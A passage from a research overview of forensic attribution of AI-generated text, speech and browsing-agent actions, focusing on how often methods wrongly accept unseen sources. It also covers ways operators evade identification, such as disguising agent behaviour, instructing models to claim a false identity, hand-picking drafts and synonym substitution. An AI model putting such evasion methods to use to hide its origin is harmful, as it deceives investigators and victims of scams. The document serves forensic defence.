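*MultiGhostBench* does hold out whole sources. It consists of 928 AI-written books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words, from five models. The researchers trained each method on four of the models and tested it on books by the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. They chose one confidence threshold per method and language and applied it to known and unseen sources alike. Their scores are macro-F1, which combines missed and wrong attributions for each source and then averages over sources, with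 1 as a perfect score. It does not translate into a false acceptance rate, but it does allow a comparison between methods. These are the English results for two of them:

| Method | Training books per model | Known sources | Unseen source |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa | 1–5 | 0.700 | 0.485 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 10–30 | 1.000 | 0.334 |
| N-gram | 1–5 | 0.447 | 0.500 |
| N-gram | 10–30 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

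XLM-RoBERTa is a neural language model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, while the n-gram method uses patterns of characters, words and punctuation. With more training books, both methods identified known sources perfectly. The n-gram method also became very good at recognising unseen sources, but XLM-RoBERTa got worse at it, perhaps because it became overconfident. XLM-RoBERTa's result is an exception to the pattern that Vaze and colleagues found in image classifiers, where models that were more accurate on known categories were also better at rejecting unseen ones.

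The strict threshold that helped the n-gram method reject unseen sources also made it reject known ones when the genre changed. On Spanish books in unfamiliar genres, it scored 0.972 when it had to name a model and 0.633 when it could decline to name one. It was also less reliable in Russian, where it scored 0.733 on unseen sources. The test is small, with 61 English books, and each book contains several hundred times as much text as a typical email.

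For text, only the Copyleaks experiment, which used four known families and four unseen models, gives both a false acceptance rate for unseen sources and an acceptance rate for known ones. Its three classifiers agreed on 98.9% of texts from the known families and on an average of about 27% of texts from each unseen model. With so few unseen models, replacing one could change that average a great deal.

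### Testing one suspect with many samples

An investigator with a particular suspect and a lot of evidence has another option. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, test whether most of a collection of code samples came from one model. Their tool, Anubis, works in four steps:

1. Generate a fresh set of samples from the suspect model.
2. Sort both sets into groups according to how probable the suspect model finds each sample.
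3. Compare how the two sets are spread across the groups.
4. Compare the samples within each group, in case two different sources happen to fill the groups in the same proportions.

A large difference at step 3 or 4 counts against the suspect. With about 2,000 samples, Anubis had an AUROC of at least 0.9 when the suspect was DeepSeek-Coder or CodeGemma and the other samples came from Stable Code. The collections it had to tell apart for this result were very different, such as one with 85% of its samples from the suspect and one with 15%.

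This could suit an intrusion that leaves thousands of commands behind, as the Hugging Face one did. But the test requires the probability that the suspect model assigns to each sample. An investigator can calculate that for an open-weight model, but the vendor of a hosted model may not reveal it. The experiments also used models from different developers, so they don't show whether Anubis can distinguish a suspect model from a fine-tuned version of it.

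*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand and Duenyas, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for collecting more text. It presents tests for whether a passage came from a known model or an unknown source, which may be a person, and proves that their chances of wrongly clearing and wrongly implicating the known model both fall exponentially as the passage gets longer. The proof covers only unknown sources that are distinguishable from the known model, which is most doubtful in the hard cases from the experiments above.

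### Speech

The best-known attribution of synthetic speech dates from January 2024, when a robocall imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed a recording and concluded that the caller had probably used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. The following month a magician, Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs' software for a political consultant. Pindrop was right about the tool, but ElevenLabs was a popular commercial service, and anyone could use it to generate samples for comparison. The case therefore doesn't show how Pindrop's method would have handled a voice from a system it had never encountered.

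Researchers call this task source tracing, and they have only recently begun to test it with unseen systems. *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025) judged that existing methods often performed poorly on new generators. *STOPA* (2025) attributes this to a lack of suitable data, and provides a dataset that systematically varies the components and settings of the speech generators. It also proposes treating source tracing as a series of detection tasks, so that an investigator can add a new system's signature without retraining. Most earlier work added a separate detector for unknown systems to an ordinary classifier.

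Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, tested rejection under conditions that resemble an investigator's. They trained a classifier on English clips from MLAAD, a public collection of synthetic speech that grows as new text-to-speech systems appear. The training clips came from 44 families of systems, and 11 families added in the collection's eighth version were treated as unseen. The classifier compares a clip's spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, with stored examples from each family. It rejects the clip if the best match is not clearly better than the second-best.

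The classifier was 99.3% accurate on known families. The same kind of classifier was 87.5% accurate at naming one of 54 individual systems, so it may be possible to identify the family from a recording but not the version. At a threshold that accepted 95% of clips from known families, the family classifier also accepted an average of 29.6% of clips from unseen families.

The rate for individual unseen systems ranged from 4.7% for MiniCPM-o-2.6 to 97.3% for Veena. The classifier matched 99.7% of Veena's clips to a fine-tune of Orpheus, which, like Veena, is built on a Llama language model with three billion parameters. Without Veena, the average would have been 22.8%. Most of the wrong matches for the other ten systems were to three known systems. For example, Sesame's system was the closest match for 77% of Voxtream's clips, although the threshold rejected many of these matches.

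Increasing the number of stored examples per family from three to six raised accuracy on known families from 99.27% to 99.65% but lowered the AUROC for unseen ones from 0.898 to 0.838. Negroni and colleagues suggest that with more stored examples, an unfamiliar clip has more chances to match one closely. As with XLM-RoBERTa, selecting the version with the best closed-set score would have produced the worse detector of unknown sources.

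Negroni and colleagues also found that, for 38 of the 44 families, the most important stored example was centred on frequencies above 3,000 Hz. A traditional phone line carries little above about 3,400 Hz, so a recording of a fraudulent call may lack much of the evidence that the classifier relies on, though they did not test phone recordings. When they tested 38 other languages, average accuracy on known families fell to 61%. Accuracy rose to 89% when they left out four families whose English training clips all came from systems with a single speaker's voice. For those families, the classifier had apparently learned to recognise the speaker. It might fail in the same way if a criminal used a known system to clone a new voice.

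Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, got much better results on a later version of the same collection. They started with a speech model pretrained on 4.5 million hours of audio in more than 143 languages, then trained an additional layer to group clips from the same system and separate them from other systems' clips. Accuracy was 99.76% with 110 known classes, and the AUROC for ten unseen systems was 0.994.

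Both studies report a "false positive rate" at a 95% true positive rate, but they use the term for opposite errors. Negroni and colleagues' method accepts 29.6% of unseen clips when it accepts 95% of known ones. Neamtu and colleagues' method rejects 2.04% of known clips when it catches 95% of unseen ones, so it accepts 5% of unseen clips. It would accept even fewer if it were set to reject 5% of known clips, as in the first study. Neamtu and colleagues' method therefore did much better than Negroni and colleagues', each on its own test.

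An investigator would have to set the threshold in advance, and Neamtu and colleagues did so using ten further systems that were in neither the training nor the test data. They do not state how many test clips that threshold caught, but their other figures imply it. If P is the share of "unknown" answers that were right and R is the share of unseen clips that the method caught, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which rearranges to

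R = F1 × P / (2P − F1).

A precision of 97.18% and an F1 score of 94.10% imply a recall of about 91%. The false acceptance rate in realistic use was therefore about 9%, compared with 5% on the systems used to set the threshold.

Part of the improvement probably comes from an easier set of unseen systems. Neamtu and colleagues first merged systems with the same architecture, such as the smaller and larger versions of Llasa, so no unseen system was another size or version of a known one. When they treated every version as a separate source, the share of known clips wrongly rejected rose from 2.04% to between 9.6% and 11.3%, depending on the score. The better method also contributed to the improvement. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier using the same pretrained speech model was 95.15% accurate on known classes, but it had to reject 66.9% of known clips to catch 95% of unseen ones.

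### Comparing the results

The image study and Negroni and colleagues' speech study have almost the same AUROC, at 0.896 and 0.898. But at thresholds that accept 95% of known samples, the image method wrongly accepted 48% of samples from unseen sources as known, and the speech method 30%. Because AUROC can hide this difference, as the previous section described, the false acceptance rate is more useful to an investigator. The number of unseen sources in the table matters as much as the rate, because a rate measured on four models is weak evidence of how a method would handle a fifth.

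| Task and study | Known sources | Unseen sources | Closed-set score | False acceptance and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Livne and colleagues | 17 generators | 10, in five draws | 95.8% | 48% on average (1% to 97%), accepting 95% of known images |
| Text, Copyleaks | 4 families | 4 models | 99.9% of unanimous answers | About 27% on average (0% to 74%), accepting 98.9% of known texts |
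| Text, Ko and colleagues, MAABench | 5 families | None | 99.7%; 74.3% on new versions and domains | Not measured |
| Text, Ko and colleagues, side experiment | 3 families | 14 models | Not reported | At least 98.5% for 12 models, 32% and 25% for two; share of known texts accepted not reported |
| Text, OpenTuringBench | 7 models | None | 99.8% | Not measured |
| Text, *MultiGhostBench*, English | 4 models | 1, in rotation | Macro-F1 up to 1.000 | Not reported |
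| Speech, Negroni and colleagues | 44 families | 11 families | 99.3% | 30% on average (5% to 97%), accepting 95% of known clips |
| Speech, Neamtu and colleagues | 110 classes | 10 systems | 99.8% | 5%, accepting 98% of known clips; about 9% with a threshold set in advance |

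## How often are unseen sources recognised from agents' actions and live chats?

A record of an agent's clicks and pauses is often enough to pick its model out of 14 known ones, but it rarely shows that a model is outside that set. If the system still answers questions, investigators can also compare two conversations, which can link incidents to the same system even when nobody can name it.

### Fourteen models on two websites

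Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of agents' actions in *Known By Their Actions*. They gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, in four sets. In two sets the agent had to answer questions using Wikipedia, and in the other two it had to find products on Amazon. Every model ran in the same harness, Midscene.js, which showed it screenshots and carried out its clicks and keystrokes. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and page changes to the millisecond.

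The researchers calculated 41 features from each record, such as the average pause between events, the delay before the first action, how far the agent scrolled and the share of its clicks that landed on links. A classifier made of decision trees then used these to identify the model. Its F1 score averaged 79% and 75% on the two Wikipedia sets and 74% and 73% on the Amazon sets. Guessing would score about 7%. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify on the first Wikipedia set, at 96%. GLM-4.6V-Flash had the lowest score of any model, 45% on an Amazon set.

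The classifier got most of its information from timing. A model's success rate had almost no correlation with how easy it was to identify, so the classifier was not simply sorting models by ability. On the second Wikipedia set, Claude Opus 4.6 got 88% of the answers right and was identified with an F1 of 69%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B got 3% right and was identified with an F1 of 90%.

F1 fell as the list of candidates grew. Going from two candidates to 14 lowered it from about 97% to 78% on the first Wikipedia set and from 96% to 74% on an Amazon set. An investigator who adds candidates to make sure the list includes the true source will therefore find it harder to pick the right one.

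### Leaving one model out

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested rejection by training the classifier on 13 models and checking whether it could tell their traces from those of a fourteenth, leaving out each model in turn. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.60, a low threshold given that guessing gives 0.50. The best was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on the first Wikipedia set. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify on that set when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was left out, its AUROC was 0.47 there and 0.38 and 0.46 on the two Amazon sets.

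The study reports AUROCs for this test but not false acceptance rates. These can be estimated roughly by assuming that the scores of known and unseen models follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that accepts 95% of traces from known models would then also accept about 59% of the unseen model's traces at an AUROC of 0.84, 90% at 0.60 and 98% at 0.38. At 0.60, a trace from a known model is only about 1.05 times as likely to pass as one from the unseen model, so passing is almost no evidence that the source is in the reference set.

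An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unseen model's traces usually get higher familiarity scores than the known models' traces. This can happen when the score is the classifier's top probability. Suppose 40% of the known models' traces get a top probability of 0.95. The other 60% come from models that resemble each other, so the classifier splits its probability between them and the top probability is 0.55. If every trace from the unseen model gets 0.80, the known trace has the higher score in 40% of the pairs of known and unseen traces, and the AUROC is 0.40.

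Open space risk makes such high probabilities likely. For example, a decision tree that labels any trace with pauses above six seconds "B" will assign that label with high confidence to an unseen model that pauses for 20 seconds.

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that a model is hard to reject as unknown when its behaviour is not distinct from that of the known models. This can't be the whole explanation for Seed-2.0-Lite, because a classifier trained on its traces separates them almost perfectly from those of the other 13 models. A classifier trained without Seed-2.0-Lite didn't need to learn these differences to tell the other models apart. Reversing the threshold, so that very familiar traces count as unknown, would help with Seed-2.0-Lite but ruin the result for GPT-5.4. An investigator would not know which kind of unseen model they had.

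The researchers propose a modest use for rejection, in which a website treats an "unknown" answer as a reason to collect more traces and add the new model to its list. This suits a website, because a false alarm does little harm and the same agent may come back. An investigator with the trace of a single incident would gain less from it.

### One log from an unfamiliar harness

All the scores above come from tests in which the harness, website and type of task matched the training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues also measured what happens when one of these changes:

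| Difference between training and test traces | F1 | F1 after training on both kinds | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73–79% | Not applicable | 7% |
| Another task set on the same website | 41–56% | 71–81% | 7% |
| The other website | 26–30% | Not tested | 7% |
| Another harness (six models) | 10–21% | 74–81% | 17% |
| Another inference engine, the software that runs the model on a server (three models) | 83–84% | 94–97% | 33% |

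The second harness was Browser Use, which gives the model a page's HTML as well as screenshots. Within either harness, F1 was about 80–83% for the six models. Across harnesses it was close to chance, so reference traces from one harness are practically useless for identifying the model behind a log from another. Some scores were well below chance, which could mean that the classifier attributed most traces to one or two models, since naming the same model every time would give an F1 of about 5%. If so, an investigator who analysed several logs from an unfamiliar harness might keep getting the same wrong name and take the agreement as confirmation.

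Training on both harnesses brought F1 back to between 74% and 81%, but the test traces came from the same two harnesses, so the result doesn't show that a classifier trained on many harnesses would work on a new one. An investigator therefore has to find out which harness produced the log, obtain a copy and run every candidate model in it. This is affordable for a public harness. Collecting the traces for the main experiment took about three days and $2,890 in hosted-model charges, and retraining the classifier took about three seconds. If the operator wrote the harness privately, the investigator can't do this.

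The task matters nearly as much, and an average score can hide a near-total failure. The classifier identified Qwen3.5-27B on the second Wikipedia set with an F1 of 97% when it had trained on that set, but below 2% when it had trained on the other Wikipedia set, although the model, harness and website were the same. Reference traces should therefore come from tasks like the one in the incident, though an investigator may have to infer that task from the log.

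Deliberate disguise causes a similar problem. When the researchers altered the agents' behaviour, accuracy fell sharply. It mostly recovered after they retrained the classifier on traces with the same alterations, but an investigator who doesn't know what the operator altered has no matching traces to train on.

The log also has to be long enough, and a dozen clicks are too few to identify a model, even in a familiar harness. Averaged over the four sets, F1 was 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, compared with 75% for complete traces. Only two or three of the 14 models had an F1 of at least 50% after 10 events, but 13 did after 100. Even with a log as long as Hugging Face's, reference samples are still needed.

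### Recognising the product and not the model

Studies of finished agent products report much higher scores, because finished products are easier to identify. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website and had seven browsing agents and 56 students use it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The agents included OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements alone identified the agent with an F1 of 99.9%, and adding browser properties raised it to 100%.

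Many of the behaviours that identify an agent come from the product's code. Browser Use clears each text field before filling it, so it triggers about twice as many "change" events on a long form as the other agents do. Skyvern inserts most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters. The developer could replace the underlying model without changing these behaviours, or remove them in an update that keeps the same model.

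The browser's properties alone were less reliable, with an F1 of about 80%. One error arose because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser properties on the same Mac. The researchers had run Atlas only on the Mac and the other two on several computers, so most of the training examples with those properties came from Atlas, and the classifier attributed all such visits to it. That result reflected how the researchers had divided up their test runs and is not evidence of which agent was more likely to visit a website.

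*Whose Agent Are You?*, the study in which three open-source agents ran on the same model, tested six agents along with people and conventional web crawlers. Its framework, MARK, combines request timing, details of the encrypted connection, web request headers and behaviour on the page. MARK identified every source correctly, and its F1 score passed 60% after three requests. These signals complement one another. For example, Gemini's and Claude's agents made almost identical connections but differed in their mouse movements and key presses.

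Wang and colleagues state that their closed-set classifier is not designed to identify unseen agents. Its performance also depends on the task. When they left one of the three tasks out of training, F1 fell to 63–80% with behaviour alone and to 93–97% with the browser's properties included.

An investigator can still learn from a correct product match which harness to run the candidate models in and, if a company hosts the product, who may have the logs.

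In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) tried to identify which model was running inside a fixed harness. The candidates were GPT-4o and five open-weight models instructed to say they were GPT-4o. The method gives the agent small tasks that tend to cause formatting errors in its tool calls, then tracks how it corrects them. It identified the right model in 96.0% of trials, compared with 29.6% for a classifier based on writing style. The style classifier's scores imply that about two-thirds of its "GPT-4o" answers were wrong. Corrections were especially useful for distinguishing models of the same family, which tended to make the same first error but correct it differently.

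The method needs an agent that will still take instructions. Its accuracy was 65.2% with one job and 92.8% with ten. Closed-set attribution can therefore work even when an agent gives a false identity. The method was not tested on any model outside the six candidates.

### Questioning a system that still answers

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) identifies the model behind a chat application by sending it eight questions. One asks who created the model, another makes a request it should refuse, and another mixes several languages in one sentence. The questions work because models differ in how they refuse requests and respond to confusing input, and these responses change little when an operator adds its own instructions. The method identified the correct model 95.3% of the time from 42 candidate versions, under operator instructions that the classifier had not seen in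 training. It was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with close relatives, including a fine-tune called Smaug.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a version they call open-set, which turns a system's answers into a list of numbers, a signature, and finds the nearest signature in a database. "Open" means that users can add new models without retraining, but the method still always names a model. It was 91% accurate for models it had trained on and 81.2% accurate for models the researchers added to the database afterwards. In both tests the true source was in the database.

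A separate classifier decides whether the model is missing from the database, and it was right a little over 82% of the time. That figure counts two kinds of error together: accepting a missing model as known (false acceptance) and rejecting a known model as missing. If the test had equal numbers of known and missing models, the false acceptance rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 36%. The researchers consider missing models a minor problem because, they say, a model is missing only briefly after its public release. That may be true of popular models, but a private fine-tune or an unreleased model can stay out of the database indefinitely.

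Bruckner's questions, which call for one-word answers, are simpler and cheaper. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. Questioning all 165 models cost $34.44.

Bruckner's test of family attribution resembles a test of unseen sources. It removes one model at a time and assigns it the family of its nearest neighbour among the rest. Bruckner grouped 17 models from assorted smaller vendors as "other". The method assigned 16 of them to a specific family, because only one had its nearest neighbour in the "other" group. Some of those matches reflect real ancestry. Cogito v2.1, for example, was nearest to DeepSeek's models, and its developer had built it from one of them. But the method can also miss ancestry. An Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen's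 models than to any Llama model.

Checking a single suspect works better. With all 40 questions, Bruckner's test accepted 7.3% of false identity claims and rejected 7.3% of true ones. That may be accurate enough for a customer checking whether a service runs the advertised model. But if an investigator compared an unseen system with all 165 models at the same threshold, the system would match about 12 of them on average.

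The answers also depend on how an operator sets up the model. In *TRAP* (2024), three models always answered "1234" when asked for a random string of four digits, so that answer could not distinguish them. Other models' answers changed with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Bruckner could set the system prompt for every model, but an investigator chatting with a scammer's bot cannot, so the method suits audits of commercial services better than investigations of a hostile system.

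### Linking incidents without naming the source

An investigator needs samples already labelled with a source's name to identify that source, but needs only a sample from each of two incidents to link them. Suppose system D, which nobody has profiled, runs rental scams in two towns. Comparing the two sets of messages may show that one system wrote both, although nobody can name it.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tested both tasks using ordinary conversation. A "detective" model chatted about customer service, negotiation and similar topics with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts. A classifier identified the right model 98% of the time, and 95% of the time when it had to choose between two sizes of the same OpenAI model. Identifying the system prompt this way would require about a thousand labelled conversations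 for each combination of model and prompt, and scammers can write new prompts much faster than anyone could collect those conversations.

To link conversations, the researchers trained a language model to read two together and estimate whether the same agent took part in both. They trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five new ones. Every pair of different agents in the main test shared a model, so only the system prompt distinguished them. The AUROC was 0.768 with one conversation from each agent, 0.83 with five and 0.943 with 50. At the thresholds they report, the method found 37% of the true links with one conversation from each agent, and made false links in 9.5% of the pairs that had different agents. With 50 conversations from each, it found 76% and made false links in 7.3%.

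The method performed only slightly worse when the models were new too, with an AUROC of 0.75 when trained on three models and tested on the other three. It works on new models because it learns from other systems which differences tend to separate two agents and which come from chance. Similarly, Livne and colleagues' image classifier could group DALL·E 3's images together without having trained on them.

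White and colleagues then tested real systems whose models and prompts are secret. Nobody could check a named attribution, but the researchers knew which conversations came from the same source. For five airlines' chat assistants, the AUROC was between 0.843 and 0.927 after they removed airline names, destinations and flight details, depending on how much text they combined. For suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp, it was 0.96 at first and 0.81 after they removed messages that appeared in both conversations. An investigator would want to keep those messages because a repeated script is evidence of a link, although another scammer can copy it.

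Two conversations can share a model and system prompt without coming from the same criminal organisation. White and colleagues treat such a match as a good sign that one organisation is behind both, but two groups could buy the same ready-made bot, and one group could run several bots with different prompts. The researchers found that the method still worked fairly well after another model had reworded every reply, which suggests that it relies more on what the agent says than on its style. It might therefore link two unrelated groups that run the same kind of scam.

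Even so, a correct link can make evidence from one incident useful in another. If the investigator in the first town identifies the operator from a sign-in log, the investigator in the second town knows whose accounts to ask about, even though neither can name the model. The account records can then be used to confirm or refute the link.

Investigators get more false links when they search a larger collection of incidents. If 100 incidents came from 100 different systems, there would be 4,950 pairs to compare, and a false-link rate of 7.3% would produce about 360 false links. An investigator who searches a database for related incidents therefore needs a much stricter threshold than one who compares two incidents that already share something else, such as a phone number or a bank account. The 7.3% rate is for 50 conversations with each system, and many victims will have only a few messages.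 In a smaller test with one model, the AUROC was 0.87 when the method used an agent's first three replies and 0.69 when it used only the first.

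## Can a source be impossible to identify even with unlimited evidence?

Yes, a source cannot be identified from its outputs alone, however many are available, if another system produces every output with exactly the same probability. Vitányi and Chater (2017) make this point in *Identification of Probabilities*, a mathematical study of learning from examples. This happens when two operators download the same model and run it with the same settings and instructions, and only linkage evidence can then tell them apart.

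Cebrian and colleagues make the much broader claim that, in realistic settings, attribution to a specific model is "provably impossible, even with unlimited data". Their proofs depend on an assumption about how the evidence reaches the investigator, and that assumption rarely fits an incident.

### Guessing a language from examples

Cebrian and colleagues treat everything a model can output as a *formal language*, which is a set of strings of symbols. Attribution then becomes a problem that E. M. Gold posed in 1967. A learner receives strings from an unknown language one at a time and guesses the language after each. Every string in the language must appear at least once, but the strings can come in any order and can repeat. If L* is the true language and H_n is the guess after n strings, the learner *identifies L\* in the limit* when its guesses eventually become correct and stay correct,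 meaning that H_n = L* for all but finitely many n.

This is a weak kind of success, because the learner may never know that its answer is right, but even this is sometimes impossible. Suppose the only symbol is x. The language L_k contains every string of up to k letters (x, xx, xxx and so on), and L_∞ contains strings of every length. If the longest string so far has seven letters, the source could be L_7, L_∞ or any L_k with k above 7. A learner that always guesses the smallest language that fits will never settle on L_∞, because each longer string changes its guess. A learner that switches to L_∞ at some point will be wrong forever if the source is L_7, because every string in L_7 is also in L_∞. So no strategy works for every language in the collection.

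In Cebrian and colleagues' version, L_∞ is a base model and each L_k is a fine-tune that can produce only a limited set of outputs. Whatever outputs an attacker leaves behind, some possible fine-tune produces exactly those. Real fine-tunes are rarely this limited, because softmax gives every next token a probability above zero. Unless the sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, a fine-tune can still produce whatever its parent can, only with different probabilities. Cebrian and colleagues make much the same point later in their paper, where they describe models as differing in what they tend to output.

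The paper covers four cases. It describes a "deterministic" model only by the set of outputs it can produce, and a "probabilistic" model by that set and the probability of each output.

| Candidates | Description of each model | Identifiable in the limit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | Deterministic | Not in general | The example of L_k and L_∞ |
| Infinitely many | Probabilistic | Not in general | The same example, with probabilities added |
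| Finitely many | Deterministic | Yes | A finite set of outputs eventually gives each model away |
| Finitely many | Probabilistic | Not always | Two models can share all their possible outputs |

The third case works because the learner can change its answer only a limited number of times. If the candidates are L_3, L_7 and L_∞, a four-letter string rules out L_3 for good and an eight-letter string rules out L_7. But this one positive result is a closed-set result, meaning that the learner needs a complete list of candidates in advance. If the source is L_10, which is not on the list, the learner settles permanently on L_∞.

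### Two models with the same outputs and different frequencies

Cebrian and colleagues prove the fourth case with two models that can both produce x, xx, xxx and every longer string of x's. Model 1 produces a string of n letters with probability 0.75/2ⁿ if n is odd and 1.5/2ⁿ if n is even. Model 2's probabilities are 1.25/2ⁿ if n is odd and 0.5/2ⁿ if n is even. Half of model 1's strings therefore have an even number of letters, compared with a sixth of model 2's.

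Gold's rules allow either of the two models to produce the sequence x, xx, xxx and so on, with each string appearing once. The learner receives the same sequence in both cases, so it cannot identify the source correctly in both.

If the strings are instead random outputs, the investigator can count the even ones. Suppose the investigator has 20 strings and names model 1 when at least seven are even. This gives the wrong answer about 6% of the time if the source is model 1 and about 4% if it is model 2. With 100 strings and a cutoff of 32, both error rates are below one in 5,000.

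It doesn't follow that attribution that fails with unlimited data must also fail with less. Cebrian and colleagues argue that it does, because they consider unlimited data the best case for an investigator. But their setting supplies unlimited strings while letting an adversary remove all information about frequency. They acknowledge that random sampling would reveal the difference, and in their own example 100 random strings are more informative than an infinite sequence arranged to mislead.

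Random sampling can also make identification possible when there are infinitely many candidates. Vitányi and Chater proved this first in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013). Their result requires that a computer program can generate the list of candidates and calculate each candidate's probabilities. If the outputs are independent random draws, their algorithm settles on the exact distribution with probability 1.

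Random sampling helps because the absence of an output becomes evidence. Suppose the unlimited model produces a string of n letters with probability 1/2ⁿ. Then one string in 128 has more than seven letters, and the chance that 2,000 random strings include none of them is about one in six million. The theorem guarantees that the right answer will eventually come, but no fixed sample size is enough for every candidate, because another unlimited model might produce long strings only once in a trillion outputs.

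### How quickly the errors fall

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari give error rates for a text of a known length. They assume that the source draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Their comparison test scores the text under each candidate and picks the one with the lowest average surprise per token,

−(1/N) Σ log p(y_n),

where N is the number of tokens and p(y_n) is the probability that the candidate gives to the nth. On average, the true source beats a rival by their *separation*, a measure of how far apart their predictions are. A separation of one nat means that the rival gives the source's tokens, on average, about 2.7 times less probability than the source does.

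In one version of the test, which treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, the chance that one of K rivals beats the true source is at most

K × exp(−N × separation² / 95.4).

Radvand and colleagues also prove that when two models draw tokens independently, the two error rates of any test must add up to at least ½exp(−N × separation). Together, the two formulas give the following lengths for one rival and error rates of 1%. The comparison is approximate because the formulas measure separation slightly differently.

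| Separation per token | Tokens that guarantee 1% errors | Fewest tokens with which any test could reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 440 | 4 |
| 0.1 nats | 44,000 | 33 |
| 0.01 nats | 4.4 million | 322 |
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The guarantees are conservative. Radvand and colleagues tried the test on 300-token texts from four open models, and it wrongly attributed a text to a model at most 2% of the time. It missed at most 4% of the texts from each model except Llama 3, for which it missed 14% of news articles and 10% of encyclopedia passages. The models Llama 3 was compared against included Llama 2, a close relative.

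Their second test needs only one candidate, so it suits a case with unknown suspects. It attributes a text to A if the text's average surprise under A is close to what A's own probabilities predict. The guarantee requires unknown sources to differ from A in this average, but a source can have different probabilities and still produce the same average. Suppose A's next word is "rent" with probability 50%, "payment" 25% and "balance" 25%, while D's probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%. "Payment" and "balance" are equally surprising under A, so D's preference for "payment" doesn't change the average, and the test attributes D's text to A at any length. With samples from D, the comparison test could distinguish the two.

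Both tests also need A's probabilities for the prompt that produced the text, which an investigator may never see. Some vendors, including Anthropic, don't provide token probabilities through their standard service. The investigator then has to estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly at each position in the text.

### Which assumption fits an incident?

Gold's definition is about whether an investigator can always succeed, even if an adversary arranges the evidence, while the theorems of Radvand and colleagues are about how often an investigator will succeed if the evidence is a random sample of what the source produces. An unedited log of an agent's actions is closer to the random-sample case. A propaganda campaign that publishes a few hand-picked posts falls between the two, because the posts are not a random sample, but the operator can't arrange an infinite sequence.

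Hand-picking among whole drafts gives an operator a limited advantage. Suppose a test wrongly clears the true source on 0.1% of its texts. An operator who generates 100 drafts and publishes the one that looks least like the source's work will avoid identification about 10% of the time. Under Radvand and colleagues' bound, 440 more tokens would cancel that advantage if the rival is one nat away. Picking every sentence from 100 alternatives is more effective, because the advantage then grows with the length of the text.

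Editing is a separate case because it produces text that the model never generated. Radvand and colleagues leave guarantees against deliberate disguise to future work. In a related experiment on telling AI text from human writing, replacing words with synonyms reduced the share of AI texts that their method detected from 82.5% to 48.6%.

*Distribution testing*, the approach behind Canonne and colleagues' tool Anubis, relies most heavily on random sampling. It tests whether a collection of outputs has the frequencies that a suspect model would produce. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens, too many to estimate their frequencies by counting, so Anubis sorts outputs into groups. Its 2,000 samples were all answers to the same programming problem, and it was still at least 80% reliable with 1,000. Few incidents leave a thousand answers to one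 prompt. An intrusion log may contain thousands of commands, but they aren't independent samples, because each depends on the ones before it.

### Do thousands of new candidates make attribution hopeless?

Cebrian and colleagues also argue that there are too many candidates to check. They took 359 models and 112 datasets from Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford University record of AI releases, up to January 2025. If there are C closed models, O open models and D datasets, and each fine-tune uses one dataset, the number of possible variants is

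N = C + O(1 + D).

By this count there were more than 30,000 variants by 2025, and the number had been doubling about every 0.5 years. If each fine-tune can use up to two datasets, the doubling time falls to 0.36 years, and with up to three it falls to 0.28 years.

These figures describe possible combinations of models and datasets, and Cebrian and colleagues note that not every combination exists. Their three growth rates imply that open models doubled about every 10 months and datasets about every 15, and the number of combinations grows faster than either because it is the product of the two. The 30,000 figure is also too low as a count of real models, since public platforms already hold hundreds of thousands of checkpoints and developers keep others private.

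When candidates are far apart, the amount of text needed to identify the source grows slowly as the list gets longer. In Radvand and colleagues' bound, errors grow in proportion to the number of rivals but fall exponentially with the length of the text. If every rival is one nat away, going from one rival to 30,000 raises the required text from 440 tokens to about 1,420, and each further doubling adds 66 tokens.

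The investigator's main difficulty is getting access to closed and private models, not computing power. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that, under optimistic assumptions, the Frontier supercomputer could score a 100,000-token text against every known model in about 1.3 seconds. They estimate that scoring everything Americans generate with AI in a year would take 200 years, but investigating a single incident doesn't require that.

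New fine-tunes make identification harder when they closely resemble models already on the list, but the investigator may not need to separate them. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), recent studies can use outputs to distinguish model families well, although prompts and sampling settings affect the results. For an investigator who only needs the family, a thousand fine-tunes of Llama count as one candidate, so the number of groups that the evidence can separate matters more than the number of possible fine-tunes. An investigator who needs the exact fine-tune can't group the candidates this way.

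### Near-identical copies and clearly different candidates

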